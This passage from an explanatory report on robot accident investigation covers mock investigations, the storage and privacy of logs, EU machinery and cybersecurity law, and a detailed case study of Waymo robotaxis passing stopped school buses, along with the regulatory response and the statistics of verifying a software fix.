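Webb, Jirotka and colleagues describe the black box as one source of evidence within a wider investigation. Their project, RoboTIPS, staged mock accidents to develop this process. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered frame around their upper body, and other volunteers acted as witnesses and investigators. The investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the recorded data. They had to work out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

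Comparing the robot's logs with witness accounts is especially useful when somebody may have tampered with the robot, because an intruder can edit a log but not a bystander's memory. If a witness saw the arm swing left but the log records no movement, the investigator has good reason to suspect the log. Witnesses also make mistakes, like the people in Berlin who thought a working arm was faulty. Video from an independent camera can help settle disagreements between a witness and the log.

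A mock accident is a good way to find missing records and unclear procedures. It shows little about how often real investigators would reach the right answer, and a staged accident with one known cause is easier to diagnose than an attack designed to look like a fault. Staging the same failure several times with different hidden causes, including tampering, would better test whether investigators can tell those causes apart.

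### Storage and privacy

Keeping every camera image is manageable for one robot but expensive for a large fleet. Suppose a robot makes two decisions a second, each from three colour images of 448 by 448 pixels, the size that π0.7 uses. Without compression, the images take up about 3.6 megabytes a second, or 13 gigabytes an hour, which adds up to about 104 gigabytes over an eight-hour shift.

The robot can instead keep the images for a day and save a few minutes around each alarm. Two minutes of images take up about 430 megabytes. But someone may have changed the robot's settings weeks before the alarm, so some records have to go back further. These records take up much less space than images. For a robot with 14 joints, storing every commanded and measured position 50 times a second takes about 160 megabytes per shift.

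Privacy is a harder problem, because a home robot's recorder may store pictures and conversations of people who never agreed to it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* lists privacy, what to record, how often and over what period among the questions that need research. Blurring faces before storage protects people but changes the inputs, so the replay may no longer match. The recorder could instead encrypt the original images and allow access only when two parties agree, such as the owner and an independent investigator. Deleting the images after a short time limits the damage if somebody breaks in, and the Eiliko case shows how much a poorly protected store of recordings can expose.

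### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will make some of these records compulsory. Its rules on "protection against corruption" require a machine to do the following:

- protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption;
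- identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and make this information easy to get at any time;
- collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with some autonomy, the law also requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to be kept for a year.

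These rules would help with checking the software, but they don't require everything needed for a replay. The one-year rule covers safety systems, such as software that stops an arm near a person, but not necessarily the policy that washes the cup. Both logs exist only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so the rules don't give an operator or an injured person a right to see them. A policy poisoned before delivery would leave no evidence of an intervention on the robot.

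The regulation exempts most road vehicles, aircraft, many household appliances and machines built specially for military or police use. Robots that reached the market under the old rules before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the rules on corruption and the five-year log, because the technical standards were not expected until late 2026. One of these standards, which covers logging and collecting evidence, appears as a draft in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026).

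*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July but left the January date unchanged. Under the amendment, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, including requirements to keep logs and report serious incidents, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), they will replace the separate technical requirements of the EU's AI Act for such machines, and their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

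The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies more broadly to products that contain software. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. From then on, products must reach the market without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025). They must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to it, although users can opt out. According to the act's preamble, makers should release security updates separately from new features where possible. This would let an operator fix a security flaw without installing a new policy that needs retesting.

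The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, also added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot unsafe. The standard is voluntary and doesn't cover home robots.

Makers' reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a maker has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred. A full notification is due within 72 hours. The Act's preamble gives malicious code in a maker's security-update channel as an example of a severe incident. Flaws found in good-faith research, like Laflamme's on the Unitree G1, don't have to be reported unless somebody exploits them. The deadlines start only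 when the maker becomes aware, so an operator who finds an unexplained change to a policy file should tell the maker at once, before finishing the investigation.

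## What did the checks on Waymo's robotaxis around school buses show?

Outside checks showed that Waymo's robotaxis sometimes drove past stopped school buses, and that some still did after the company updated every affected car. Nobody has yet established whether the update failed. Some of the later cases may have had other causes, and in at least one, a person gave the car a wrong answer.

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped until the arm folds back in, so it is unusually clear what a robotaxi should do.

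### The Atlanta video and Austin's cameras

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off. Someone filmed the car on a phone as it stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove along its other side, past the stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and sign weren't visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

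The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only one incident, taken from a media report. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others.

Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed school buses several times in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported nothing, and the district's police reviewed the footage only after the news from Atlanta. The cameras had recorded 12 violations by October and 19 by 20 November.

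That day, Austin ISD sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that put the average at 1.5 violations a week. In one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving for about four hours every morning and every afternoon. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

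### An update with an unexpected side effect

Waymo gave its account of the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall form it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Tests that covered only the new prediction method could easily have missed the problem, because the feature that moved the car was old.

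The recall was for software, so no cars had to be brought in. Waymo had already installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In the new version, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of its way. Waymo reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November.

The fault may not explain every violation. Austin had recorded 19 violations by 14 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault. Education Week (2026) reports nine more violations in Atlanta over a period that began in May 2025. Any before the August release must have had another cause.

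### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin school district in a letter that it had updated its software to deal with the problem. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter, and the district concluded that the updates weren't working. But all five happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still updating its cars, so the cars involved may have had the old software.

The later violations are harder to explain this way. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December. Early that month, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, as saying that "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the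 district had counted 24 violations in total, although Education Week gives 23.

These numbers suggest, but don't prove, that the violation rate fell after the fix. There were about five new violations in the following two months, which included roughly six weeks of school. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the expected number was nine. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still have been about a 12% chance of five or fewer.

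### When a remote assistant gives the wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes one of the later violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, but nobody crashed.

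This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If it is right, the driving software's first decision was correct, but the assistant's answer was wrong. Training the software to recognise buses better might mean it sends fewer questions, but it wouldn't correct an assistant's mistake. The November fix wouldn't have helped either, because it dealt with a different reason for driving on.

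Waymo is still responsible for a system in which one assistant's wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm the answer before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would delay the car by a few seconds when the first answer is right.

On the district's video, a car that follows a remote assistant's wrong answer looks the same as one with faulty software. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) therefore asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance, provide video of any remote assistance in each incident, and give each car's exact software version. The public doesn't know how many of the other violations involved an assistant.

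### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars, to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) reports that, according to the agency's filing, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

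Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate. The violations Austin recorded before the fix happened within about three months, and almost a year has passed since the fix. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the three months before the fix and 60 in the twelve months after it. Then 60% came after the fix, but the monthly rate fell from about 13 to 5. NHTSA's earlier inquiry covered any passing of a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the cause, so its count may include incidents the fix was never meant to prevent. The agency has kept the totals confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates.

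Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. This doesn't contradict NHTSA, because many of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds that Waymo will answer NHTSA's questions and is open to discussing how recalls should work for software that changes over time.

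If Austin's cameras and ticketing worked as before, seven months without a citation is strong evidence of improvement. There were roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, and at the old rate Austin alone would have recorded about 30 violations in that time. But the lack of citations doesn't show that the November fix was enough, because a later update could have caused the improvement. And in a city whose buses have no cameras, a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

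### Who noticed, and how

| Observer | Means | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Monitoring of its own cars | A car that slowed for a bus and drove on in September, then a rising rate of such events in October |
| Somebody in Atlanta | A phone | One violation, which led to the federal inquiry |
| Austin's bus drivers | Their own eyes | Nothing that they reported |
| Austin's school district | Cameras on every bus | 19 violations by mid-November and about five more by mid-January |

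Waymo's own monitoring worked to some extent. The first event it found was on the same day as the Atlanta video, although it is unclear from the NHTSA recall report whether this was the event in the video. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and had a fix ready by the end of the month.

The cameras outside Waymo's control were still important because a car's logs can contain the same mistakes its software made. If the software doesn't recognise a stopped school bus, an automatic search of the logs for stopped school buses won't find that encounter. A camera on the bus records the car regardless of what the car's software detected. Waymo also couldn't decide which of the district's recordings to release, and their dates let the district challenge the company's assurance that the problem was solved.

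Outside cameras can also help measure how good the maker's monitoring is. Suppose cameras in one city film 20 violations and the maker had already found 15 of them, a detection rate of 75%. If the maker found another 60 violations in cities without cameras, and its monitoring is equally good there, the true number in those cities is about 80. NHTSA asked Waymo how it had learned of each incident, and the answers would allow a comparison like this.

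The cameras record violations but not the times a car stopped properly, which makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than people in these situations. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that its cars did far worse than people. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations between August and late 2025, and Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. Comparing that percentage with human drivers' record would require knowing Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, which is the figure needed to settle the disagreement.

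### How many encounters does it take to verify a repair?

A repair can pass a large test even if it did nothing. Suppose a fault occurs once in 2,000 encounters with a stopped bus. The probability that it never appears in 1,000 test encounters is:

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the failure rate is 1 in 2,000, an operator who repairs nothing has a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 6,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,000.

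The four-hour test in Austin was much too small to reliably find a fault this rare. If each of the two cars had met a bus every two minutes, the test would have included 240 encounters and still had an 89% chance of missing the fault. A car park also has little of the traffic that might make the software calculate that it is blocking a bus. A test like this is useful for finding frequent faults and for checking whether the cars detect the lights and stop arms on different makes of bus.

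A working fleet can collect the evidence much faster. If 3,000 cars each met one stopped bus per school day, they would have 6,000 encounters in two school days. Somebody would have to score all of them, including the ones the software didn't recognise. Showing that an update had halved the fault rate would take longer, because the formula given earlier for comparing two policies requires about 94,000 encounters with each version.

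Gradual updates help because, for several days, some cars have the new software while others still have the old version. Both groups meet the same weather and school timetable, so comparing them is fairer than comparing October with December. The operator should choose at random which cars to update first, because otherwise differences between the groups' routes could look like an effect of the repair.

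Verifying a repair on the road involves real children, so an operator may want to restrict its robots in the meantime. Waymo did this for a different fault in 2026, when it limited freeway driving after problems around construction zones. According to the NHTSA recall report, it started updating its cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Stopping during school-bus hours, as Austin had asked, would have been a similar precaution. But the cars would then not have met the buses needed to verify the fix, so Waymo would have had to bring some cars back with safety drivers on board.

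### What companies have to report

An NHTSA order, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires companies that operate automated cars in the United States to report certain crashes. Under this order, Waymo had to report that one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA, citing Waymo, recorded that the child had minor injuries.

Driving past a school bus without hitting anything doesn't trigger the same reporting duty. NHTSA's information request has a separate category for incidents that weren't reportable under the order, and the agency had learned of the Atlanta case from the media. If companies have to report only crashes, regulators may not learn of a dangerous habit until it causes one.

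NHTSA has much more power after it opens an inquiry. It could require Waymo to provide videos, test results and an explanation of the software's decisions, and could fine the company up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond properly. Waymo also had to describe the fault publicly when it filed the recall, so outsiders have its account of the August release.

### Does the case apply to other robots?

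The case is good evidence that updating one part of a robot's software can cause bad behaviour in another, and that a repair can fail, so an operator has to keep counting violations afterwards. Both problems could easily occur in a warehouse or a hospital. The case attracted attention because violations continued, so it doesn't show how often repairs to other robots fail. It also involved a fault and human error rather than an attack, so it doesn't test methods for detecting tampering.

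Most robots would be harder to check from outside than Waymo's cars, which drive in public, have number plates and pass school buses fitted with cameras. Waymo also owns all the affected cars and could update them in under two weeks. A robot that unloads dishwashers works in private homes, usually with no camera except its own. Its owner may delay updates, and no law specifies how it should do tasks such as putting away a wet knife.

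Most robot makers also have no comparable duty to report crashes or defects to a public agency. The Machine Record, a private register of incidents involving commercial robots, relies on press reports in its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*, even though this case has extensive federal records. A register like this will probably miss a kitchen robot's dangerous behaviour if no journalist hears about it, so a lack of reports about a robot is weak evidence that it behaves well.
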